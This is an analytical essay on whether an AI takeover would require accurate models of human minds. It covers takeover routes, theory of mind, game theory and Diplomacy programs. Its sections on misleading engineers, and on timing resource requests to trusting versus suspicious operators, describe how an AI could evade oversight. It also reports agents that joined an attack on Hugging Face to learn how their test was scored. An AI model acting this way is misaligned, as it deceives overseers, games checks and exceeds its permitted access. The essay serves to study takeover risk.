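# Whether the ability to take over from humans would require accurate models of human minds

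## The argument step by step, and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control over the future, whether by force, deceit, persuasion or a gradual handover, and humans can no longer take it back. Most work on the subject concerns how likely this is and how to prevent it. A narrower question is what a system would have to know about humans to take over. Many writers assume it would have to know a great deal, because humans run the power stations, armies and chip factories and would presumably resist. Some also infer that a system that understood people this well would recognize when it was hurting them, and a few infer that it would then refrain from doing so.

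Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. To take over, an AI must overcome people.
2. Overcoming people means deceiving, manipulating or outmanoeuvring them.
3. That requires accurate prediction of their beliefs and emotions.
4. Such prediction includes recognising psychological harm, meaning a lasting change for the worse in a person's mental life, such as trauma, depression, or loss of trust or self-direction.
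5. A system that recognises harm has a motive to avoid it.

Authors tend to state two or three of these steps and take the others for granted. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2019) gives a version of step 1 in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he writes that an AI seeking power would stay "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people built its processors, infrastructure and robots. Steps 2 and 3 appear in takeover scenarios. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists persuasion based on very good psychological models as one way a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could win. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* follows an imaginary AI named Alex, whose knowledge includes "the psychology of its human designers".

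### The reassuring use and the alarming use

The reassuring use of the argument relies on all five steps and covers two cases. If an AI understands people badly, it cannot outwit them, so they stay in charge (steps 1 to 3). If it understands them well, it sees the suffering its plans would cause and has a motive to drop those plans (steps 4 and 5). The conclusion is that any AI that understands people well enough to be dangerous would also understand them too well to be cruel.

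Arguments of this kind often start from stories about an AI that carries out its instructions in a monstrous way. For example, programmers tell an AI to maximise human happiness, and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls such stories incoherent because they need a machine that is clever enough to be unstoppable but still believes that benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. Loosemore quotes with approval Bill Hibbard's 2006 objection to a similar story, in which an AI fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. That AI can control a galaxy but cannot tell a smiley face from a human one. Pinker makes the same complaint about a machine "so brilliant" that it can rewire brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it misunderstands what people meant.

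Loosemore and Pinker both discuss an AI whose designers wanted it to serve people, and they argue that it would not misread that wish. This claim is much narrower than step 5. It implies that any AI that understands people is safe only if understanding people also brings good will towards them. Pinker writes in the same essay that being smart is "not the same as wanting something". He is responding to people who fear that a clever machine must want to dominate, but his remark seems to count just as much against the hope that it must want to be kind.

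In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that human empathy for animals probably emerges because people model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, as this is the most efficient way to do it. He suggested that an AI that modelled others in the same way might come to care about sentient life, and that companies should try to build one. Simple Heart's personal blog post *We are nowhere near AGI* interprets this more strongly, as a prediction that AI will care about sentient beings as a by-product of becoming intelligent. Yet in the same interview Sutskever said that evolution had "baked in" human social desires by some means he could not explain, which suggests that caring may need more than an efficient model of others.

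The alarming use of the argument keeps steps 1 to 4 and rejects step 5. The dangerous system is then the one that knows people well, because it knows their weaknesses and that knowledge doesn't restrain it. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the worry is that superintelligence "won't care what we want, not that it won't know".

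In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged the field to put more effort into AI that does not model humans, arguing that a system with accurate models of people is close in design to one that uses those models to manipulate them. They imagine an AI that plans a city's mass transit system. If the AI knows nothing about the people who will judge its plan, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good, but if it has a model of what they approve of, the plan may look good to them only because the AI used that model. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to keep an AI this ignorant of people, because even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it.

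People on both sides accept step 3, that no system could take over without knowing humans well. If it is false, both have a problem, because an AI could be dangerous while ignorant of people, and keeping it ignorant would provide less safety. Chess gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, though how closely it resembles politics is a separate question. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts how Garry Kasparov beat the computer Deep Blue in 1996 and credited much of his success to working out the machine's priorities when it could not work out his. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

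### The false-belief task, and a rule that passes it

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and emotions to them. Their standard test is the false-belief task. In its best-known version, a child watches a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally does not know that the marble was moved. Children under about four tend to choose the box, where they know the marble is.

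A child who says "basket" may not have grasped that Sally holds a false belief. As Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, the child could be using a rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. To follow this rule, the child has to remember what Sally saw and when, but does not have to think about her beliefs. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* raises the same possibility about infants, who in that experiment seemed to extend one person's belief to someone else. An infant who applied a general rule about where people look would behave the same way, although the design could not rule out other explanations.

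Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe the difficulty in general terms. Let A be the actions an observer sees and M the mental state a human observer infers from them, so that the human computes some function f with f(A) = M. A machine computes its own function f′, with f′(A) = M′. A test such as Sally-Anne checks whether M′ = M, but not whether f′ = f, that is, whether the machine reaches the answer in the way people do. They compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and shows self-recognition by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass the test, but this would not be evidence of self-recognition.

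The same doubt applies to AI systems. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, the language model GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief problems, about the same share as six-year-olds, but other researchers found that trivial changes to such stories made models fail. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, coped consistently better with reworded questions and altered stories. They attribute this to greater robustness in finding the right answer and doubt that it reflects a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that scores improved over training but depended strongly on wording, such as whether the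 question contained the verb "thinks".

### Behavioural models and mental-state models

The rule about where people look is a small example of a *behavioural model*, which predicts what people will do from what an observer can see, without representing their beliefs or feelings. A *mental-state model* represents beliefs, desires and emotions as causes of what people do. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, illustrates the difference with Jill, who is wearing running clothes, red in the face and out of breath, and is filling a glass at the tap. One observer infers that Jill is thirsty and therefore predicts that she will drink. Another makes the same prediction directly from her clothes, her breathing and the glass.

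A behavioural model can generalise to new cases and support long chains of inference, and it is hard to prove that a creature is using anything more. Borg describes the comparative psychologist Daniel Povinelli's argument that anyone who attributes a mental state has only behaviour and surroundings to go on, so a rival explanation in those terms is always available. For example, when a low-ranking chimpanzee heads for food that a dominant one did not see the experimenters hide, it may know what the other animal saw, or it may have registered only whether an unbroken line ran from the other's open eyes to the food. Borg rejects the behavioural account for humans because she thinks behaviour reading can predict what people will do only if the observer has already attributed beliefs and desires to them.

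To separate the two kinds of model, an experimenter has to vary the mental state while keeping the visible cues constant. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that did this with 92 pet dogs. The dogs learned which of two tunnels, identical except in colour, contained a transparent screen and which an opaque one. In the first experiment, a woman then stared through one of the tunnels towards a bucket at the far end. The dogs could not see the screens at that point, and she behaved the same way at both tunnels, so a dog could work out whether she saw the bucket only by remembering its own experience of the screens. The dogs were no more likely to follow her gaze when the screen was transparent. In the second experiment, they did not go first for a forbidden treat that the opaque screen hid from her. Human infants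 and great apes have done better on comparable tests. Dogs are otherwise very good at noticing whether a human is paying attention, so these results seem to show a limit of a capable behavioural model.

Manipulating someone takes more than predicting what they will do, because the manipulator has to change it. Moore and colleagues use the term *planning theory of mind* to mean choosing actions that will change someone's mental states, based on a causal model of those states. If you want to talk a friend into a vegan diet, it helps to know whether the friend values animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends hours cooking, so you can choose your arguments accordingly. Whether successful persuaders work like this is an empirical question, which Moore and colleagues examine in their experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between predicting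 another agent's mental states and adapting one's own behaviour to the prediction.

### Knowing a feeling and being moved by it

Steps 4 and 5 rely on a distinction between two abilities that are both commonly called empathy. Suppose a manager criticises Ana in front of her whole team at a meeting. At lunch Ana says it was nothing, but she answers in single words and hasn't touched her food. Tom works out that she feels humiliated and that any question about the meeting would make it worse. He is using *cognitive empathy*, which is the ability to know what another person thinks or feels. If he also feels hurt on her behalf, he has *affective empathy*, which means that her feelings move him.

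Tom can use the same knowledge of Ana to change the subject or, if he wants her job, to bring the meeting up again while the manager is listening.

According to step 4, anything that predicts people well enough to beat them must have enough cognitive empathy to know when it is hurting them. A purely behavioural model might be a counterexample, because it might predict that Ana will skip meetings for a month without representing humiliation anywhere. Step 5 adds that this knowledge comes with a motive not to hurt people. Affective empathy would be one source of that motive, and Sutskever's shared circuit would be a way to get such empathy with few extra resources. Another source might be a moral judgement that the harm is wrong.

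### Accurate about whom

The word "accurate" in step 3 has at least three readings. An AI might need to predict one particular person, such as the engineer who can switch it off. It might need to predict people on average, as a supermarket forecasts bread sales without knowing what any given customer will buy. Or it might need to predict how institutions such as ministries, markets or armies behave when an order arrives or fails to arrive.

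*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay on historical analogies for AI, relies on the institutional reading. With a few hundred Spaniards, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, exploited an existing civil war among populations weakened by disease, and dismantled the command structures that held millions of people together. On this account, Pizarro needed to know how much of the empire depended on one man far more than he needed to know how that man felt. Pinker also stresses institutions, but to the opposite effect. He holds that norms and laws account for nearly all the variation in freedom of thought across times and places, and technology for almost none, and he faults people who predict disaster for leaving out norms and laws. If he is right, an AI that sought power would have to take account of institutions at least as much as individual minds.

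The choice of reading matters for step 4. A model of one engineer accurate enough to be used to deceive her for a year would probably have to include some of what she fears. A model of average behaviour might include only the share of people who panic at a given piece of news, and a model of a chain of command could leave out feelings entirely.

Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Steps 1 and 2 depend on which ways of taking power depend on what people think and decide, which the next section covers. The evidence for step 3 comes from game theory, a theorem about what general agents must have learned, and experiments on persuasion and deception. Step 4 depends on whether predicting people amounts to recognising psychological harm. Step 5 gets the longest discussion. It starts with the reply that an AI could understand harm and not care, then turns to the dispute in moral philosophy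 over whether knowledge of suffering can motivate an agent by itself. It ends with studies of psychopathy and tests of AI systems, which examine whether an agent can recognise harm without holding back from causing it.

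## Which ways of taking power depend on predicting people

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument treat a takeover as a contest that an AI wins by outwitting people. AI systems could also end up in control through better weapons and factories, by gradually taking on work and decisions that people hand over for their own reasons, or by helping some humans seize power from others. A real takeover would probably mix these routes, but each requires an AI to know different things about people.

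### Winning over or misleading the people in charge

Suppose an AI runs on a company's computers, engineers read its output, and any of them can shut it down. If it has aims they would object to, it can't pursue them openly. A plain request for more computing power, for instance, might make the engineers ask why. To choose its moment and its wording, the AI has to predict what these particular people will notice, how they will explain it to themselves and what they will do next. The predictions have to be detailed and consistently right, because a single suspicious engineer can undo a year of careful behaviour. The engineers can also ask the AI every five minutes whether they would be happy with the results of its plans. If it knows the answer is no, it has to lie, and its lies have to fit everything they can check.

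The number of people an AI has to predict may be small, though. A property developer who wants to build on a popular meadow can ignore the residents' protest if the decision lies with one planning officer who never hears about it. She needs to understand the rules, the officer and how the office works, but not the residents. An AI might likewise need accurate models of three or four people and almost no knowledge of anyone else.

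An AI could mislead people without predicting them, even on this route, where step 3 (the claim that beating people requires predicting them accurately) looks strongest. Its answers about its plans might have little to do with the information it holds. Language models first learn to continue text, and developers have no reliable way to ensure that the answer to "Will this plan hurt us?" reflects the model's own forecast. If the model answers with a fluent "no" and the engineers believe it, they have misled themselves without the model having to represent their beliefs.

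Repeated testing can have the same effect. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that engineers who find a flaw in a system's output will reject the output, modify the system and test it again. Each round removes only the flaws the engineers can see, so after enough rounds they may be left with a flawed design that passes their checks, even if the system does not detect that anyone is checking. A moth that looks like bark deceives birds in much the same way, without a model of a bird. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure toward deception is weaker than the pressure inside a system that aims at approval directly, because it acts only when someone runs a test. Accidental deception could get one bad plan approved, but it is harder to see how it could carry a takeover through many steps while people watched and reacted, since each step would have to deceive them by chance.

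### Technical and physical superiority

An AI could instead rely on outperforming people at technical work. It might break into computer networks, design weapons, or run mines and factories without human workers. Most of what it would have to predict, such as whether a program has a flaw or how much weight a drone can carry, does not depend on what anybody believes. People could still cause delay and opposition, but rough estimates of both may be enough, for example how many days administrators usually take to repair a known flaw. The AI could get these estimates from records of past behaviour, which would make them a very simple behavioural model.

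In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated program scored their test. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It recognized that this might be social engineering (tricking people into letting an attacker in) and asked the other agents for consent, but ethical objections stopped the plan. The agents broke in with almost no knowledge of people, but a break-in is much less than a takeover, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, two days after the attack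 intensified.

A takeover attempt would have to survive many responses of that kind. An AI could do so by predicting how people will respond, or by being too strong for them to stop.

### Gradual handover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI has to seek power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems have never been able to run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and because somebody pays the buyer to work too.

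If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't. Wages fall, and people become less important as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think humans might stay rich for a time while losing their influence, which they call relative disempowerment. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

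Gradual loss of control doesn't require a system to predict how people will feel about losing control, because nobody is planning for them to lose it. A manager may replace the accounts department with software because it is cheaper, and the software only has to be good at accounts. *Gradual Disempowerment* says the process could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. *Gradual Disempowerment* also warns that the process could go ahead even if every AI did what its designers intended. This weakens the hope that a system that recognised harm would refrain from it, since an accounting program that cared about accountants would still put them out of work if firms kept buying it.

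Their account of culture does involve psychology. They expect AI systems to become better than earlier technology at finding and exploiting human weaknesses, for example as romantic partners with unlimited patience or as makers of entertainment that people can't put down. But a behavioural model might be enough for this too. One precedent they give is A/B testing, where a company shows two versions of a page to different groups of users and keeps the one that holds their attention longer. Thousands of these tests can produce something close to an addiction, even though the procedure doesn't represent loneliness or boredom. They add that harmful ideologies have so far been limited because those that ruined their followers ran out of people to spread them. AI systems that spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

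In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with every reaction making matters worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, fought over them and sometimes changed their course. What people believe can matter more than the facts. For example, if the customers of a sound bank think it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might set off a social conflict before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

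This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in one area would undermine resistance in another, because companies that profited from replacing humans could spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion. Neither paper measures how strong the resistance would be, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so in advance. Still, Jedlička's objection bears on whether a takeover would require models of human minds. If people resist successfully, the gradual takeover does not happen. If they resist and some AI tries to keep the handover going, that AI has to anticipate them and win them over, as in the contest described in steps 1 and 2. But the resistance might also fail because it came too late or its members disagreed, and then nobody would have needed to predict it.

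### Help from humans who want power

Some humans would welcome an AI's help in taking power. For example, a president who has lost an election and wants to stay in office may already know which generals are loyal, which judges are frightened and what story the voters might accept. The president still needs labour to watch the opposition, run the ministries and carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. An AI that supplies this labour can leave most of the work of predicting people to the president. It needs to predict only the president, and only roughly at first, since someone who badly wants power will usually accept help in getting it. Similarly, Pizarro did not have to work out how to divide the Inca empire, because civil war had already divided it.

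AI labour also reduces the number of people the president has to understand. Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocrats have needed some popular support, or at least acquiescence, because they depended on their citizens for work, taxes and military service. A ruler needs to know much less about morale among soldiers if machines do the work of the police and tax offices.

At this point a human has taken power, and the AI has only helped. But the president now relies on the AI for almost everything and has driven out many of the people who could have kept it in check. If the AI plans to take control itself, it has to hide this from the president, which again requires an accurate model of a particular person. It might not need a plan, though. A tired ruler may keep handing over decisions because that is easier than making them, until the AI makes them all and the ruler can no longer take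 them back.

### Ants, engineers and the gap in power

People build houses on top of ant colonies without predicting where the ants will gather or whether they will defend the nest. Even perfectly coordinated resistance by the ants would make no difference. Humans have wiped out many species in this way, by clearing forests or introducing predators, without giving the species much thought. The Hawaii chaff flower died out because people were building nearby, without any strategy for eliminating it.

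An AI with a comparable advantage over humans could treat them as builders treat ants. For example, it could kill everyone by removing the oxygen from the air to keep its machinery from rusting. A very capable system would probably foresee the deaths, but it could do so by understanding human physiology, without understanding psychology.

The comparison with ants makes it plausible that an AI could destroy people without hating them, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that an AI could gain control without ever planning around them. Unlike ants in the path of a builder, engineers can switch off a computer, and they will want to if they see it acquiring power. An AI that they can still stop has to consider what they will notice. The comparison therefore fits an AI whose advantage is already overwhelming better than one that is still gaining power.

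Some people who take the comparison seriously think the advantage need not be very large. They point to contests between humans, in which a competent person often beats a badly organised group without paying it any attention. The developer who wants to build on the meadow is an example, but she can ignore the residents only because she has persuaded the planning officer, which required her to understand the officer.

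An example with invented numbers shows how the value of predicting people depends on the gap in strength between the AI and humans. Suppose an AI can either ask its operators for more computers or wait for a better opportunity. Asking leads to success 80% of the time if the operators are trusting and 10% of the time if they are suspicious. Waiting leads to success 40% of the time in both cases. If the AI can't tell which kind of operators it has and treats the two as equally likely, asking gives it a 45% chance (the average of 80 and 10), slightly better than waiting. If it can tell, it asks trusting operators and waits with suspicious ones, which raises its chance by 15 percentage points, to 60%. A much stronger AI that would succeed 99% of the time whatever it did, with either kind of operator, would gain nothing from the same knowledge.

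So the need to predict people is greatest for a system that has real options but that people could still defeat, and it shrinks as the gap in power widens. Even at that middle level of power, the AI in the example only has to sort operators into two groups, which it might do from records of how they treated earlier requests. It would need a model of their mental states if the records weren't enough, for example because it wanted to ask for something nobody had asked for before.

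Any AI that gains an overwhelming advantage will probably have started in the weaker stage, since it would first run on computers that people own. It could get through that stage without understanding people if they failed to notice what it was doing, or if they gave it the advantage themselves because firms were competing or a president was ambitious. Otherwise, steps 1 and 2 seem roughly right about the early part of a takeover and become less true as it proceeds.

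### Building AI that does not model people

If an AI in the middle of the range needs to understand people to beat them, one possible defence is to build AI that doesn't understand them. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more safety researchers to work on this. They are mainly concerned about models of how people judge things, such as a program that predicts which outcomes somebody will approve of. They distinguish what a person will approve of from what that person would want after careful reflection, and much of the danger comes from the difference.

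Kumar and Garrabrant worry that an AI could make the city transit plan look good by modelling the people who judge it. Suppose, with numbers that are again invented, that half of the plans a system might produce are good, and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 90% chance of being good. If the system uses a model of the inspectors to get 80% of its bad plans approved, that chance drops to 53%, even though the inspectors are working as carefully as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

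Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming mistakes. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's objective, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, which does little harm. An AI meant to satisfy human preferences will use what it knows about them to frustrate them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the worst outcomes depend on information about what people care about, the same information that makes an AI safer in the reassuring use of the argument. They add that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated beings "mind crime".

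Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to make an AI useful if it does not model people. Even if it can prove theorems or build things atom by atom, someone still has to work out what to do with those abilities. A plan to change the world also has to account for how society will respond. If a government wants an AI's help in stopping other countries from building dangerous systems, for example, the plan's success depends on whether those countries comply, retaliate or cheat. If the AI cannot think about that, humans have to devise the plan themselves, and the AI can only supply technology for it.

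Competition makes this worse, because a useful system needs a lot of information about what people want, and a company that withholds it will tend to lose customers to one that provides it. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world would be less likely to form models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Since then, the leading systems have been language models, which are trained on huge amounts of human writing.

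Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, debated the proposal with Garrabrant in a conversation published in 2021. They agreed that an AI that models people is closer to manipulating them than one that doesn't. By then Garrabrant had another reason for avoiding human models, which he thought was stronger than those in the 2019 essay. He argued that a ban on thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulating them. Someone inspecting an AI's inner workings might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones is much harder, and Garrabrant doubted anyone could do it for a superintelligence.

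Shah started from the view that an AI's task mostly determines how much it learns about humans. Whatever the training method, a physics system needs to know little about them, while a marketing system needs to know a lot. He was happy to steer AI towards physics and engineering for this reason.

Garrabrant replied that a system can learn about people from being overseen. Human feedback need contain very little about the humans giving it if they check only whether an answer is correct, but if they also judge how the system reasons, the system can learn what they find convincing and what makes them suspicious. Shah accepted the point. He guessed that such feedback might increase a physics system's information about humans tenfold, a figure he admitted he had made up, but would add only about 1% for a system that worked in sales or marketing.

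The supervision that might catch a manipulative AI also gives it information it could use to manipulate people. Shah still preferred supervision because he expected it to be good enough to prevent manipulation. He thought a plan built on it was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that relied on AI without human models. Garrabrant was pessimistic about both approaches. He argued that they carry different kinds of risk, so researchers should study both until they know which is worse. Much of their disagreement is about how well humans will be able to tell what an AI is thinking, and neither had evidence that could have settled that question.

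Shah did think that an AI's ignorance of humans would protect people for a while. An AI that was somewhat better than humans at science but knew little about them would probably fail to time a betrayal well, because that requires a model of the people being betrayed. He was far more afraid of the same system at much higher levels of ability. If it had goals, it might look for more resources and come across the humans who control them. It could then learn about humans very quickly, though it might not need to if the ant comparison holds at that level.

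## What winning against people requires knowing about them

Step 3 of the argument assumes that nobody can beat people without predicting them accurately. Game theory has many counterexamples, in which a player can be sure of doing well against an opponent it knows nothing about. A theorem published in 2025 gives step 3 more support, because it implies that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions, and an AI's surroundings include people.

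### Beating an opponent without a model of them

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value, the average result a player can guarantee however the opponent plays. Game theorists call a strategy that guarantees it a *minimax* strategy, because it minimises the most that the opponent can gain. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a minimax player in a balanced game does not lose on average against anyone.

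In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to pick at random, with each option equally likely. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so it averages 0.25 a round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. The minimax strategy averages 0, as it would against any other opponent.

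In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper because the opponent favors rock needs a model of that opponent. The model can be very simple, since a tally of past choices is enough to show the preference for rock. Profiting from a particular opponent's habits in this way is called *opponent exploitation*, and it is risky because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. Minimax play, which chooses each move at random with equal probability, avoids this risk and needs no model of the opponent. Predicting when the opponent will notice is harder than spotting the habit, and might require some idea of what they think is going on.

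Minimax play is usually stronger than it is in rock-paper-scissors, where no choice is a mistake against someone who mixes all three equally. In chess, Go and poker, people often make moves that do badly against good play, and a minimax player gains from those mistakes without predicting them. Programs can approach minimax play in such games by *self-play*, which means playing against copies of themselves and adjusting towards whatever wins. The results may look nothing like human play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the poker program Libratus outplayed champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets", which top players did not use at the time.

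Poker also involves deceiving people, which is a reason to need a model of them according to step 2 of the argument. But a player can work out how often to bluff from the size of the bets. In a simplified last round, there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100, either with a hand that is sure to win or as a bluff with one that is sure to lose. An opponent who calls a bluff wins $200, and one who calls a real hand loses $100. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling earns a third of $200 minus two thirds of $100, which is zero. Folding also earns zero, so the opponent does equally well on average by calling or folding. The bluffer doesn't need to know which the opponent tends to do, or what the opponent believes about the cards.

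Programs have since beaten top human players at games with more room for deceit. One is Barrage Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces and bluff about them. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that the program Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the game's four top-ranked players.

In the online war game Generals.io, each player sees only their own territory and the squares next to it, and wins by capturing the enemy's base. A player can feint on one side of the map while moving an army round the other. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for a week on four graphics processors, only on games against itself. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

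The Generals.io program tracks its opponent using a record of how the other side's total army and land have changed over the last 512 turns. From this record, it can infer whether the opponent is expanding or saving up troops behind the fog. It would get the same kind of information if the opponent were another program. It has no information about people in particular, such as which flank they tend to leave open when they are losing.

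### When it matters what other players expect

The minimax guarantee is much less useful when players have interests in common. For example, two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each scores 1. If they choose differently, they have to stop and each scores 0. A program that learns by self-play will settle on one of the two conventions, but it can't learn from the rules which one people use. If it has learned to keep left and the local drivers keep right, it will score 0 every time, even though it always scored 1 in self-play.

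A program that doesn't know which of two driving conventions people follow could toss a coin at each meeting, which guarantees it 0.5 on average whatever the other driver does. If it knows the local convention, it scores 1. With a thousand equally good conventions, choosing at random guarantees only 0.001 on average, while knowing the right one still scores 1. Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop sign, which has to follow human custom even if it has found its own solution.

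Adding players causes similar trouble, even when they compete for a fixed prize, because two of them can gain by cooperating against a third. A player who prepares for the worst has to assume that all the others will join forces, and the result that player can guarantee against them may be close to nothing. Extra players don't always cause this trouble, though. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to help each other.

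### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same moment. An order can support another player's army, and a player can hardly win without such help, although only one can win. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

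Researchers at Meta first trained a program called DORA through self-play alone, without any human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full seven-player game, it did no better than average against six programs trained on human games. When one of those programs played against six copies of DORA, it lost by a wide margin. The two kinds of program had learned different conventions, so whichever was in the minority did badly.

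Starting DORA's training from an imitation of human play helped only somewhat, because self-play gradually pulled it away from human habits. Pure imitation had a different weakness. Jacob and colleagues note that programs which only copy experts, in games that need long plans, tend to play much worse than the experts. They therefore combined the two in a method called piKL. The program first learns from past games how often people choose each move. It then looks for moves with a high expected score, but pays a penalty for departing from human play, and a number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. After a long enough search, the probability of choosing a move a is proportional to

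τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is how often people choose it and Q(a) is how good it is.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is better by 0.1 points. With λ = 1, the program chooses B about 11% of the time, nearly the same as people. With λ = 0.1, it chooses B about 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01, almost always.

Bakhtin and colleagues extended this into DiL-piKL, which allows λ to differ between players. When the program plans a move, it treats each player as someone who might stay very close to human habits or care almost entirely about the score. It then chooses its own move with a very low λ, which leaves it free to take advantage of the fairly human behaviour it predicts from the others. They used the same method during self-play, so the program also learned which positions are good when human-like players will make the next moves. They called the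 resulting program Diplodocus.

They tested it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one program, and the humans knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. If all seven players did equally well, each would score a seventh of the points, or about 14%. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the country they started with.

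| Program | What it learned from human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-like play throughout training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | How to reply to an imitation of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Nothing | 13% | 32 |

The scores have margins of error of three or four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the scores do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Nor do they clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. The much larger gap between Diplodocus and DORA is the one that matters for step 3. DORA, which had mastered the two-player game without learning anything about people, came 32nd when it played among them.

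BRBot exploits its model of people as fully as it can. It trained against opponents that only imitate human moves, so it learned to profit from blunders that those opponents make more often than real people do. In a separate test against a mixed population of programs, BRBot scored 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. An exploiter does well only as long as its model is right, so always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors carries the same danger.

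Diplodocus needed a model of people, but the one it had was fairly thin. It combined statistics on which moves people make in which positions with the assumption that people try to score points, which is close to a behavioural model with a goal added. Its designers did not build in any representation of trust or resentment, although both are common among Diplomacy players. The players were also anonymous, so Diplodocus had only a model of people in general and could not use anyone's past games.

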